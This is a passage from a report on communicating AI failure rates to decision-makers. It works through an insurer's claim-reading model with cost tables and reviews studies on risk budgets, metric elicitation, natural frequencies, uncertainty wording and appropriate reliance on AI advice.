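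Claimants also have interests, but they don't take part in the discussion. If the manager's figure for the cost of an error includes only the insurer's own expenses, it leaves out the harm to a family that waits a month for its money.

### The division of labour

| Figure | Who supplies it | At office B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in each condition | Testers | 4%, 12%, 25% and 40% |
| Share of each condition (the deployment mix) | Operations staff | 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% |
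| Cost of an error, and how many are tolerable | Managers | Not yet known |

The work is divided according to who is in a position to know each part. A tester who guesses the mix will probably assume equal shares, and one who guesses the cost of an error is making a business decision without the authority to do so, possibly without noticing.

Suppose the insurer has staff read every photograph and every handwritten form at office B. They would read 500 of every 1,000 forms. If they make no mistakes, errors would fall from 191 to 36, and the remaining errors would all be on clean and faint scans. That is 500 manual readings to prevent 155 errors, or about 3.2 readings per error prevented, so the arrangement saves money if one error costs more than that many readings.

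That compares the arrangement only with doing nothing, so the next table adds other options. It gives each option's total cost per 1,000 forms for three possible costs of an error, using the cost of one manual reading as the unit and treating the model's own readings as free.

| Forms sent to staff | Manual readings | Errors left | Total if an error costs 3 readings | Total if it costs 5 | Total if it costs 10 |
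|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 573 | 955 | 1,910 |
| Handwriting | 200 | 111 | **533** | 755 | 1,310 |
| Handwriting and photographs | 500 | 36 | 608 | **680** | 860 |
| Handwriting, photographs and faint scans | 700 | 12 | 736 | 760 | **820** |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The cheapest option, in bold, changes with the cost of an error. For each condition, manual reading pays when

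cost of an error ÷ cost of a manual reading > 1 ÷ failure rate.

The break-even point is 2.5 readings for handwriting, 4 for photographs, about 8.3 for faint scans and 25 for clean ones. If one error is as bad as 3.5 readings, sending both photographs and handwriting to staff is better than doing nothing, but sending only the handwriting is better still.

This rule does not depend on the deployment mix, so the break-even points are the same at office A. The mix does determine the amount of work. If photographed and handwritten forms go to staff, they will have to read 8% of the forms at office A and half of them at office B, which may not have enough staff to do so.

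The uncertainty in the test results matters only near a break-even point. The failure rate for photographs has an interval of 19.5% to 31.4%, so its break-even point is between about 3.2 and 5.1 readings. More tests on photographs might change the decision if the manager considers an error as bad as 4 readings, but would not if the manager considers it as bad as 10.

Staff also make mistakes. If they misread 2% of the forms they receive, they reintroduce 10 errors per 1,000 forms, and the break-even point for the whole arrangement rises from 3.2 to about 3.4. Someone also has to sort the forms. Photographs may be easy to recognise by file type, but if a clerk has to open every form to look for handwriting, much of the saving disappears.

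### Two published schemes for adding costs

*Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general way to combine test results with the damage that errors cause. It uses the definition of risk from statistical decision theory, which is the average loss that a decision rule causes. The tester defines scenarios, runs the model in each and uses a loss function to estimate the damage its outputs would do. The average damage in a scenario is a "key risk indicator", and the overall risk is the weighted average of these indicators. If every error does one unit of damage, this is the same calculation that gave office B's 191 errors, but the method also allows some errors to do more damage than others. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's vision system that misses a pedestrian does more harm if it has classified the surrounding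 area as drivable.

This could reverse the insurer's priorities. Suppose a wrong payment amount costs as much as 20 manual readings and any other error costs as much as one. If 10% of errors on handwritten forms and 40% of errors on photographs involve the amount, the average error costs 2.9 readings on a handwritten form and 8.6 on a photograph. The expected loss is then about 1.2 readings per handwritten form and 2.2 per photograph, even though the model misreads handwriting more often.

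Schwerdtner and colleagues also store the result of every test separately, so that users can change the weights or add scenarios without running the model again. Operations staff can then update the mix each month and keep using the tester's results.

Schwerdtner and colleagues demonstrated their calculation on 20 image classifiers, including several trained to resist attacks. They used the probability of a changed classification as the loss and weighted all the indicators equally. The demonstration therefore shows that the calculation works but not that it measures real damage, and they leave realistic loss functions to future work. They suggest that the final figures support an informed choice of model, but they did not test this with people who had to make that choice.

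*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme in which an organisation assigns each use of AI to a risk class. Each class has a "failure budget", the largest acceptable weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

| Risk class | Budget per 1,000 requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
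| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service, claims assistance |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes |

A manager can understand a budget without any statistics, but it is less clear whether these budgets are the right ones. Bajaj describes the limit of 1 in 1,000 as consistent with the Basel banking rules but cites a different law for them, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. The numbers are best read as one researcher's suggestions.

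The paper's worked example also contains a mistake that could mislead a board, because a reader who saw only the final status could not detect it. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one critical failure and one of high severity. That makes 5 weighted failures, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget. The paper reports 50% and a status of "WARNING", but under its own thresholds 50% would be "ELEVATED" and the correct figure of 5% is "HEALTHY".

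After staff in office B take over the photographs and handwriting, the model makes 36 errors on the 500 forms it still reads, or 72 per 1,000 requests. If the insurer classes the system as claims assistance and every error as medium, that is more than 14 times the budget. The budget would then conflict with the earlier calculation, in which this arrangement had the lowest total when each error counted as 5 readings. The conflict is useful if it makes the manager ask whether 5 readings is enough to cover the harm to claimants.

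The budget also counts only failures that someone has observed. Bajaj judged that no alert had revealed the failure in 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents, so a system can look healthy because nobody is checking its output. As with the risk framework, nobody has yet tested the budgets on decision-makers. Bajaj checked the paper's classification of incidents with a second annotator, but did not study whether having a budget changes managers' decisions.

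### Finding out what an error costs

Both schemes need a figure that managers may not have. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) argues that people often state absolute preferences inaccurately, and proposes asking them to compare two systems instead. Metric elicitation uses these comparisons to work out how much a person thinks each kind of error matters.

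Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, carried out what they describe as the first implementation with real users. The task was cancer diagnosis, where a system can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. They assumed that a person scores a system by the formula

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP,

where TP is the share of all patients whom the system correctly flags as having cancer, TN is the share whom it correctly clears, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. A person with a = 0.125 treats one missed cancer as being as bad as seven false alarms, since 0.875 ÷ 0.125 = 7.

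The software showed two sets of results side by side, as a flow chart and a bar chart of outcomes per 100 patients, and the participant clicked on the preferred one. After each round of four comparisons, it halved the range of possible weights, until the range was narrower than 0.05. It then showed 15 random pairs, without announcing the change, to check whether the weight it had found predicted the participant's choices.

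Ten well-educated people aged 25 to 28 took part by video call. Five had no knowledge of machine learning, and five had none of healthcare. The estimated weight predicted at least 87% of the check choices for nine participants and 73% for the other.

In the interviews afterwards, every participant could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two systems on screen was easier than putting a number on the difference. They also struggled with some of the practice questions about the charts. They asked for the percentage of actual cancers that each system caught and a description of how each error would affect a patient.

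The weights imply that one participant treated a missed cancer as about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while two others treated it as about 31 times as bad. The second figure is very rough, because the final range was about 0.03 wide around a weight of 0.031, which allows a ratio from about 20 to 63. Even so, the difference between participants is far too large to come from rounding alone. If managers differ even half as much, which manager is asked could matter more than running another thousand test cases.

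The study is weak evidence that the method recovers people's real values. As Ali and colleagues point out, it did not compare the method with a simpler one. Many of the random pairs may have been easy, in which case a crude rule such as "prefer whichever system misses fewer cancers" could also have predicted most of the choices. The check measures whether people chose consistently within one session, but someone can be consistent while misunderstanding what a false alarm involves. The choices had no consequences, and the participants were not choosing on behalf of an organisation.

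The insurer could still use the idea without any software. The manager sees the five options for office B, showing only the columns for manual readings and errors, and picks one. Choosing to send only handwriting to staff implies that the manager considers one error as bad as 2.5 to 4 manual readings. Also sending photographs implies a range of 4 to 8.3, and adding faint scans to both implies 8.3 to 25. If the range surprises the manager, that is a good reason to discuss it before anyone uses it.

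### One overall score or a profile

A manager with ten systems to review in a week would probably prefer one number for each, because a single score is quick to read, makes systems easy to rank and can be checked against a threshold. Schwartz and Waters criticise scores without context, but they also say that leaders often need simple "gists" of value and risk.

A score also has less obvious advantages. With a long profile, a salesperson and a critic can each find a row that suits them. A buyer choosing between two systems has to weigh the rows somehow, and doing so by impression is not obviously better than using stated weights. Separate limits for each row also create false alarms. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent limits through bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

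The usual objection to a score is that it doesn't show its weights, as happened with the claim reader's equal-weight accuracy, to office A's disadvantage. This is an objection to using one score for both offices. A defender of scores can answer that each office should calculate its own, from its own mix and costs.

That answer fails when the decision-maker can change how people use the system. A rival claim reader that fails on 19.1% of forms in every condition would make 191 errors per 1,000 forms at office B, exactly as many as the original, so the two would have the same score. If the photographs and handwriting go to staff, the original's errors fall to 36, but the rival's fall only to about 96. If one error counts as 5 manual readings, the best arrangement with the original totals the equivalent of 680 readings per 1,000 forms. The best arrangement with the rival is to send nothing to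 staff, which totals 955. The original is much the better purchase because its failures are concentrated in forms that can be sent to staff, but nobody could tell this from the scores.

Schwerdtner and colleagues calculate a final score, but they also give a related reason for keeping the parts that make it up. One training method made their classifiers considerably more resistant to attacks but left them about as vulnerable to other disturbances. An engineer who saw only the improved total would not know which problem remained.

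The score is therefore best calculated from a profile for a particular decision. When a site's mix and costs are settled and the only choice left is which system to buy, the manager may read just the score. When the options include restricting the system's use or adding human checks, the manager needs the profile's rows. A summary for office B could still be short: the model gets about one form in five wrong, or about one in 28 if staff handle the photographs and handwriting. Experiments could test whether managers do better with that sentence, the full table or both.

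### Setting the standard before the results arrive

The claim-form results support accuracy figures from 60% to 96%. Someone who sets the acceptance criterion after seeing the results can choose the figure and the threshold together, so almost any decision will look justified. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that has spent a year on a system will find good reasons why clean scans are the fairest test.

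A model that fails too often can also pass a test by luck. Suppose the limit for faint scans is a 10% failure rate and the model's true rate is 12%. The model would pass a test on 200 forms a little under one time in four. If the team can run three separate tests and report the best, the chance of a pass rises to more than half.

A criterion that prevents this has to be quite detailed. The insurer might write, "At office B, with staff reading photographs and handwriting, no more than 50 forms in every 1,000 may contain an error, weighted by last month's mix." The estimate is 36 per 1,000, which passes, but uncertainty in the failure rates gives a range of about 26 to 51, so the system fails if the upper end has to be below 50. Unless the criterion specifies which figure counts, people will cite whichever one supports their view on launching. Testing twice as many clean and faint forms would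 lower the upper end to about 46 if the failure rates stayed the same, so the insurer should also decide beforehand whether to allow a larger test.

A fixed criterion also has drawbacks. Nobody can set a limit for a failure they have not imagined, and a manager who has never seen such a system may ask for something impossible or far too lenient. A small pilot can help, provided that the final test uses different forms. If testers discover a serious new failure, the insurer should add a limit for it, even though the criterion was meant to be fixed. Relaxing a limit that the system has just failed to meet deserves more suspicion. For any change, the insurer should record the old limit, the new one, the reason and who approved it.

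Bajaj argues that an organisation should assign the risk class before it selects a model, and that legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams should all be involved, because this is a business and legal decision. All four can contribute, but a limit that belongs to four teams may have no one to defend it when a launch is late. It makes more sense for the limit to belong to the manager who has authority over the deployment and will answer for the errors. Testers should advise on whether a limit is measurable and how many cases it requires, but they should not choose it, because they do not bear the consequences and may be tempted to pick a level the model can reach. The product team is also poorly placed to choose, because it usually gains from a launch. At office B, the manager should also need the agreement of whoever runs the post room, because the limit of 50 depends on staff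 reading 500 forms in every 1,000.

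## Experiments on how people read performance figures

The insurer's row for faint scans gives a failure rate of 12% (24 errors on 200 forms), with an interval from 8.2% to 17.2%. A tester can write each part of that row in several ways, and researchers have tried many of these on readers, usually with medical risks and occasionally with machine-learning results. Most participants were lay people or students answering test questions, and none of the experiments below used robustness results, so applying their findings to a failure profile involves some guesswork.

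### Plain labels and flow charts

When a model sorts cases into two groups, testers often report its results in a confusion matrix, a table with four cells. For the X-ray classifier, the true positives are the pneumonia cases it flags and the false negatives are those it misses. The false positives are healthy patients it flags, and the true negatives are healthy patients it clears.

*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studied how people with no training in machine learning read a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes. The table showed results from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the US will reoffend. All seven interviewees and 98% of the 102 survey respondents had trouble with the terms. One interviewee knew "positive" from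 the doctor's office and couldn't tell whether here it meant a high-risk label or an actual new offence. About half of the survey respondents did not know in which direction to read the table, and 45% were confused by its layers of headings.

In the main experiment, 483 people recruited online each saw one of five displays and answered 11 questions, with a bonus of up to $2 for correct answers. Some questions asked for a number in the display, some for a comparison, and some for a prediction about a new defendant.

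| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | "Easy to understand", 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "didn't re-offend", added about 1.5 correct answers (95% interval roughly 0.9 to 2.2). The flow chart added another 0.7 (interval about 0.1 to 1.4). Shen and colleagues mention no correction for comparing three charts with the matrix, and the flow chart's gain would not be statistically significant after the usual correction. The flow chart also didn't do significantly better than the bar chart. The evidence for changing the labels is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular chart.

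The researchers asked participants whether the display was easy to understand, not which display they preferred. Only the plain labels raised the ease rating. Among the four displays with plain labels, the flow chart had the most correct answers and the lowest ease rating, though the differences in ease could be due to chance. Some participants said the new designs took getting used to. An organisation that picks a chart by asking managers which looks easiest may well miss the one they would read most accurately.

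Preferences also differ by field. In *Words and numbers*, a 2024 study, 36% of journalism students preferred percentages, compared with 18% of medical students. Students scored about the same on a numeracy test whichever format they preferred.

Once a display is reasonably clear, redesigning it may do little to improve comprehension. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared several well-designed ways of showing survival rates and side effects of breast cancer treatment, and found no difference in comprehension. Women with low health literacy understood the survival rates less well in every format.

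For the X-ray classifier, these results favour replacing "FNR at blur level 3: 0.22" with "missed on blurred scans (level 3): 22 of every 100 pneumonia cases". It is also important to specify that the 100 are pneumonia cases. Shen and colleagues asked two questions that have different answers: what percentage of people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, and what percentage of people with a high-risk label did not reoffend. Plain labels did not significantly improve scores on the set of questions that included these two. A manager could similarly take the 22% to mean that 22% of the patients whom the classifier clears have pneumonia.

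### Testing whether a reader understands the standard

A reader also has to know what the tester counted as a failure. The closest evidence comes from research on fairness metrics, which compare how a system treats different groups of people. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) presented these metrics as rules that an employer must follow. In the first study, 147 US adults read a rule called demographic parity, which requires that men and women have the same chance of a positive outcome such as a job offer. On average, they answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly.

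The second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules, all about hiring:

- demographic parity;
- equal false negative rates, so that qualified men and qualified women miss out on offers equally often;
- equal false positive rates, so that unqualified men and unqualified women get offers equally often;
- equal rates of both kinds of error.

The average score was 53%. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so this is not far above what guessing would give. The scores are also noisy. Saha and colleagues dropped questions that didn't fit with the others, which left between four and eight questions, depending on the rule used to drop them.

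Education and the rule people read best predicted their scores. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school (interval 4 to 23 points). People who read the rule about false negatives scored 11 points lower than those who read about demographic parity. Several people in the false-negatives group did not see why an employer would turn down qualified candidates, and Saha and colleagues suspect that this distracted them from the rule.

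How well people thought they understood was an unreliable guide to how well they did. Confidence rose moderately with the score in the first study (a correlation of 0.39), but the second study found no relationship. Saha and colleagues don't explain the difference, though a score based on only four questions may be too rough to reveal a relationship. They also asked participants about their expertise in relevant fields but did not include it in the statistical models they compared, so the results do not show whether self-described experts understood more.

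Some participants replaced the stated rule with their own idea of fairness. In the first study, people who said they had applied only the rule scored an average of 7.1 out of 9, while those who used their own ideas averaged 4.9. Saha and colleagues conclude that people used their own ideas because they had not understood the rule, not because they disliked it. People who disliked the rule tended to score slightly higher.

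A manager at the insurer who assumes that only wrong payments count as errors might call the 12% error rate for faint scans clear and still misunderstand it. The tester would learn more by showing the manager a few processed forms, including one with a misspelled street, and asking which count as errors.

### Counts and percentages

Suppose the claim reader can flag forms that it may have misread. It flags 80% of the forms it gets wrong, but also 10% of the forms it gets right. At office A, where it misreads about 69 of every 1,000 forms, what share of the flagged forms are wrong? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

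(0.069 × 0.8) / (0.069 × 0.8 + 0.931 × 0.1) ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

People find this hard and often give the 80% as their answer. Counts make it easier. Out of 1,000 forms, the model misreads 69 and flags 55 of them. It reads the other 931 correctly and flags 93 of those. So 55 of the 148 flagged forms are misread. Counts like these, which all come from one population and keep each group at its real size, are called natural frequencies. "80 of every 100 misread forms and 10 of every 100 correctly read ones" would not qualify, because it doesn't show that most forms are read correctly.

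Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed the advantage of natural frequencies over probabilities in 1995. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, report that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers in that work from 16% to 46%. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, gives 22% and 48%, apparently because it counts different versions of the problems. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed the advantage on average, though it was smaller when both formats came with pictures.

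Most people still get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong when the figures are given as natural frequencies. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report that McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis found success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In their own study, many participants who received natural frequencies turned them back into probabilities and then got stuck. *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning* adds that readers may need a certain level of numeracy before natural frequencies help them.

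Calculations with more steps are harder. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem about a virus test. With natural frequencies, 36.2% correctly worked out how many people with a positive result were infected, but only 4.9% did so for people who tested positive twice. Earlier studies of repeated tests had given participants the counts for the second step, which made it much easier.

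The students also saw the problem as odds ("10 to 990") with a multiplier for a positive result. They found this format harder to understand, and fewer of them (21.6%) solved the single-test problem. Yet they rated the same test as more accurate when they saw it in odds, so a confusing figure can evidently make a system look better.

It seems safest to do such calculations for the reader. If office A put the flagged forms through a second, independent check with the same error rates, about 44 of the 53 forms flagged twice would be wrong. The insurer should print that result, because few managers would work it out from the 80% and the 10%.

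The case for counts is weaker when the reader only needs a single failure rate. Most of the experiments tested problems like the flagged forms, and they don't show that people understand "24 of 200" better than "12%". Percentages are also easier to apply to a different number of cases. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* found that when the question concerned a different number of cases from the data, participants did better if they were asked for a probability. The head of the post room, who wants to know about next month's 1,500 faint scans, has this kind of question. Writing "12% (24 of 200)" gives readers both formats, and the count shows how small the test was.

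Readers can safely add up the errors per 1,000 forms at each office, which are natural frequencies because they follow the real mix of conditions. The same is not true of the counts from the test itself, because the tester ran 200 forms from each condition regardless of its real share.

*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a 2023 review, summarises some simpler advice. People compare numbers more easily when the denominators match, and they find round numbers easier to understand. They also tend to see 1 in 10 as less likely than the same ratio written with larger numbers. For office B's manager, "about 190 forms wrong in every 1,000, or about 40 with staff help" would be easier to compare than "one form in five wrong, or one in 28 with staff help", because both figures have the same denominator.

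### Relative and absolute change

If an update lowers the failure rate on clean scans from 4% to 2%, medical researchers would call the halving a relative risk reduction and the drop of 2 percentage points an absolute risk reduction. The number needed to treat would be 50, because the update prevents one error in every 50 clean scans.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 systematic review, covers 35 studies of such formats. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. As a rough guide, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive figure in the table means scores were higher with the first format.

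| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction v number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In the Cochrane review, relative reductions made the same benefit look larger and were more persuasive than absolute reductions. If scores follow a bell curve, the standardized difference of 0.66 in persuasiveness means that the average reader of a relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of readers of an absolute one. The two groups understood the figures equally well on average. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, says that relative figures reduce understanding. The review does not support that claim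 but cannot rule it out, because its interval for the difference in understanding runs from −0.39 to 0.43.

*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial whatever number they saw. Participants understood the number needed to treat least well. This counts against the "number needed to harm" of 14 that Gringras uses for unsafe responses from language models. "About 7 more unsafe responses in every 100" is probably clearer.

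Doctors also respond to wording. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug to prevent death from heart disease. Of 132 doctors told that the drug cut the risk of such a death over ten years by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Of 136 told that it raised the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% agreed. Both descriptions fit a fall in risk from 2% to 1%, but the doctors who read "50%" did not know the starting risk. They may have assumed a much higher one, which would have made their answer reasonable. The second version also described survival instead of death, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of giving absolute figures.

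Giving the rate before and after the change avoids most of this. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a report of a randomised trial, cites earlier evidence that people judge an effect more accurately from the rates with and without treatment than from the relative reduction. The insurer's row would then read "12 errors per 100 faint scans, compared with 4 per 100 clean scans".

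### Words for how often something fails

Many reports to managers replace numbers with words such as "rare" or "high". Medicine leaflets in the EU have long used such a scale, on which a "common" side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of patients and a "rare" one in fewer than 1 in 1,000. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 systematic review, describes how 120 patients on statins interpreted the scale, based on their average estimates of how often a side effect occurs.

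| Term | Patients who read the word | Patients who read the number |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 18.0% | 2.1% |

People who read side effect frequencies in words gave estimates far above the words' official meanings. Numbers helped a great deal, but the average estimate for the rare side effect was still at least 20 times too high. Four experiments with more than 750 people in total also found that words led to substantial overestimates. In a study of 187 people, however, numbers improved accuracy for only two of four side effects.

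In its climate reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings moved closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

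On the EU scale, the claim reader's 12% failure rate on faint scans would be "very common". A developer might well call the same rate "occasional", and a manager who sees only the word cannot recover the number. If the insurer uses words to help managers scan a long table, it should put the rate beside each one, as in "high (12%)". A definition in a footnote or appendix is unlikely to be enough, since IPCC readers could also have looked the terms up.

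### Intervals and trust

Testers may leave out the interval because they fear it will make the result look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read facts about topics such as unemployment with no mention of uncertainty, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

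For the faint scans, that favours "12%, probably between 8% and 17%" over "about 12%, although this figure is uncertain". However, the experiments concerned public statistics and news readers, not managers with a stake in a launch.

A small fall in trust is also not always desirable, because readers should trust a 0% failure rate from 20 tests much less than one from 2,000. For a deployment decision, whether managers would ask for more tests after seeing only 20 matters more than whether they find the tester trustworthy.

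### Managers and real decisions

Few of these experiments involved people who approve or buy systems. Cochrane's review looked for studies of policy-makers and found none. It found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, which suggests that expertise in a subject does not protect people from the effects of wording. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

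Hoffrage and colleagues tested 181 executives and 259 business students in classrooms. They had seven minutes for two problems, such as this one: supplier A provides 30% of a company's materials and supplier B the rest; 15% of A's materials and 10% of B's are defective; what is the chance that a defective item came from A? (It is 39%.)

| Group | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
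|---|---|---|
| Students | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| Executives | 26.6% | 36.2% |
| All participants | 19.7% | 38.8% |

In the paper's main result, natural frequencies almost doubled the share of correct answers, but most of the gain came from the students. The executives' improvement was not statistically significant and was significantly smaller than the students', so the evidence that natural frequencies help managers is still limited. Hoffrage and colleagues speculate that executives rely more on intuition from similar problems at work, so the format matters less to them. Doctors have shown a much larger benefit. In an earlier study described in *Communicating study results to our patients*, 1 of 24 physicians solved a clinical problem when given probabilities, compared with 16 of 24 when given natural frequencies.

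A test question also differs from a decision at work. A manager at the insurer could phone the tester or take the problem home, which the executives could not do. But the manager may have less than seven minutes to read the whole profile and, unlike the executives, may have a stake in what it shows.

A manager who misreads a failure rate would get it wrong on a comprehension test but may still make the right decision. By the break-even rule for manual reading, a manager who thinks an error costs as much as 10 readings should send photographs to staff whenever the model fails on more than 10% of them. The tested rate is 25%, so a manager who remembers it as 15% or 40% will still choose correctly. If the manager thinks an error costs as much as 5 readings, the threshold is 20%, and remembering the rate as 15% leads to the wrong choice.

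## Experiments on telling people where a system fails

A manager can also read a failure rate correctly and still choose badly. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system. Similarly, telling people where a system fails might only make them trust it less, rather than help them reject wrong outputs.

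### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, measured it by having people answer a question alone, see an AI's advice and then give a final answer. They calculated two rates:

RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the advice was right and the first answer wrong

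RSR = correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse.

Suppose a clerk at the insurer disagrees with the claim-reading model on 100 forms, and the model is right on 80 of them and the clerk on 20. If a warning makes the clerk overrule the model ten percentage points more often, whether or not the model is right, the clerk rejects 8 more correct readings and 2 more wrong ones, a net increase of 6 errors. To be useful, the warning has to make the clerk overrule the model mainly where the model is wrong.

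### The influence of an overall accuracy figure

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how a model's stated accuracy affects people's willingness to follow it. Participants read about people at speed-dating events and predicted who would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

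In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. The researchers told some people that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave the others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. People who were told 90% or 95% generally followed it more often than the rest, and the figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. After that, the original figure explained only about 1.4%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

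Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the accuracy that participants observed. After seeing the model score only 55%, people who had been told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it significantly more than people who had been told 60%. When the stated figures were further apart, at 90% and 50%, they still had an effect. Observed accuracy had an effect whichever figure people had been told.

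Managers usually approve a system before anyone in the organisation has used it, which is when the stated figure is likely to have the most influence. A pilot would give them some experience, but a pilot run only on clean scans would not show the insurer's managers how the system handles handwriting.

Even an uninformative accuracy figure can raise trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model. They trusted its predictions more if they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which is no better than guessing when half the reviews are fake. The effect almost disappeared when people also saw the 50% explained as a frequency.

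Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, not whether they were right to do so. Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of good decisions. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the speed-dating task again in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* and found that stated accuracy explained 3.5% of the variation in self-reported trust, but less than 1% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer.

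### Naming the cases where a system is weak

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closest to testing a failure profile against a headline accuracy figure. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, and another saw an AI's answers and a stated accuracy of 90%. A third group saw the same information plus a warning whenever a case was of a type the AI often got wrong. One warning gave the AI's accuracy on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and another covered two woodpecker species it confused.

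The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance. Each participant saw 20 ordinary cases, of which the AI got 19 right, and two weak groups of five cases each. It got two right in one group and one in the other.

People with the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds. There was no significant difference on satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. The more relevant comparison is with people who had the AI and only the 90% figure, and the warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy above theirs in any of the three tasks.

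The warnings made a significant difference in one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. On these birds, people who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse than people working alone, while people who also saw the warnings did not.

Each group in each task had at most 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the other hand, the headline accuracy figure was 90%, while the AI was right only 73% of the time, and this overstatement should, if anything, have favoured the warnings.

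People may not know how to use a warning, as the experiment with fake reviews shows. The AI was right on only one in five reviews with many exclamation marks. Because there were only two possible answers, participants could have been right on four in five by always reversing the AI's answer, yet the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants were unsure whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. An instruction such as "Type in handwritten forms yourself" may therefore help the insurer's staff more than a warning such as "40% failure rate on handwriting".

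In this experiment, the warnings, which gave specific information about the AI's failures, did not significantly change how much people said they trusted it, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

### Choosing which failures to teach

Mozannar and colleagues had less success in 2023 when they taught people about a language model's weak spots. The lessons did not make people more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that someone may know a model is likely to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it without its help. They reused the earlier questions and lessons but asked 20 people, before and after the lessons, whether they would use the AI for each question.

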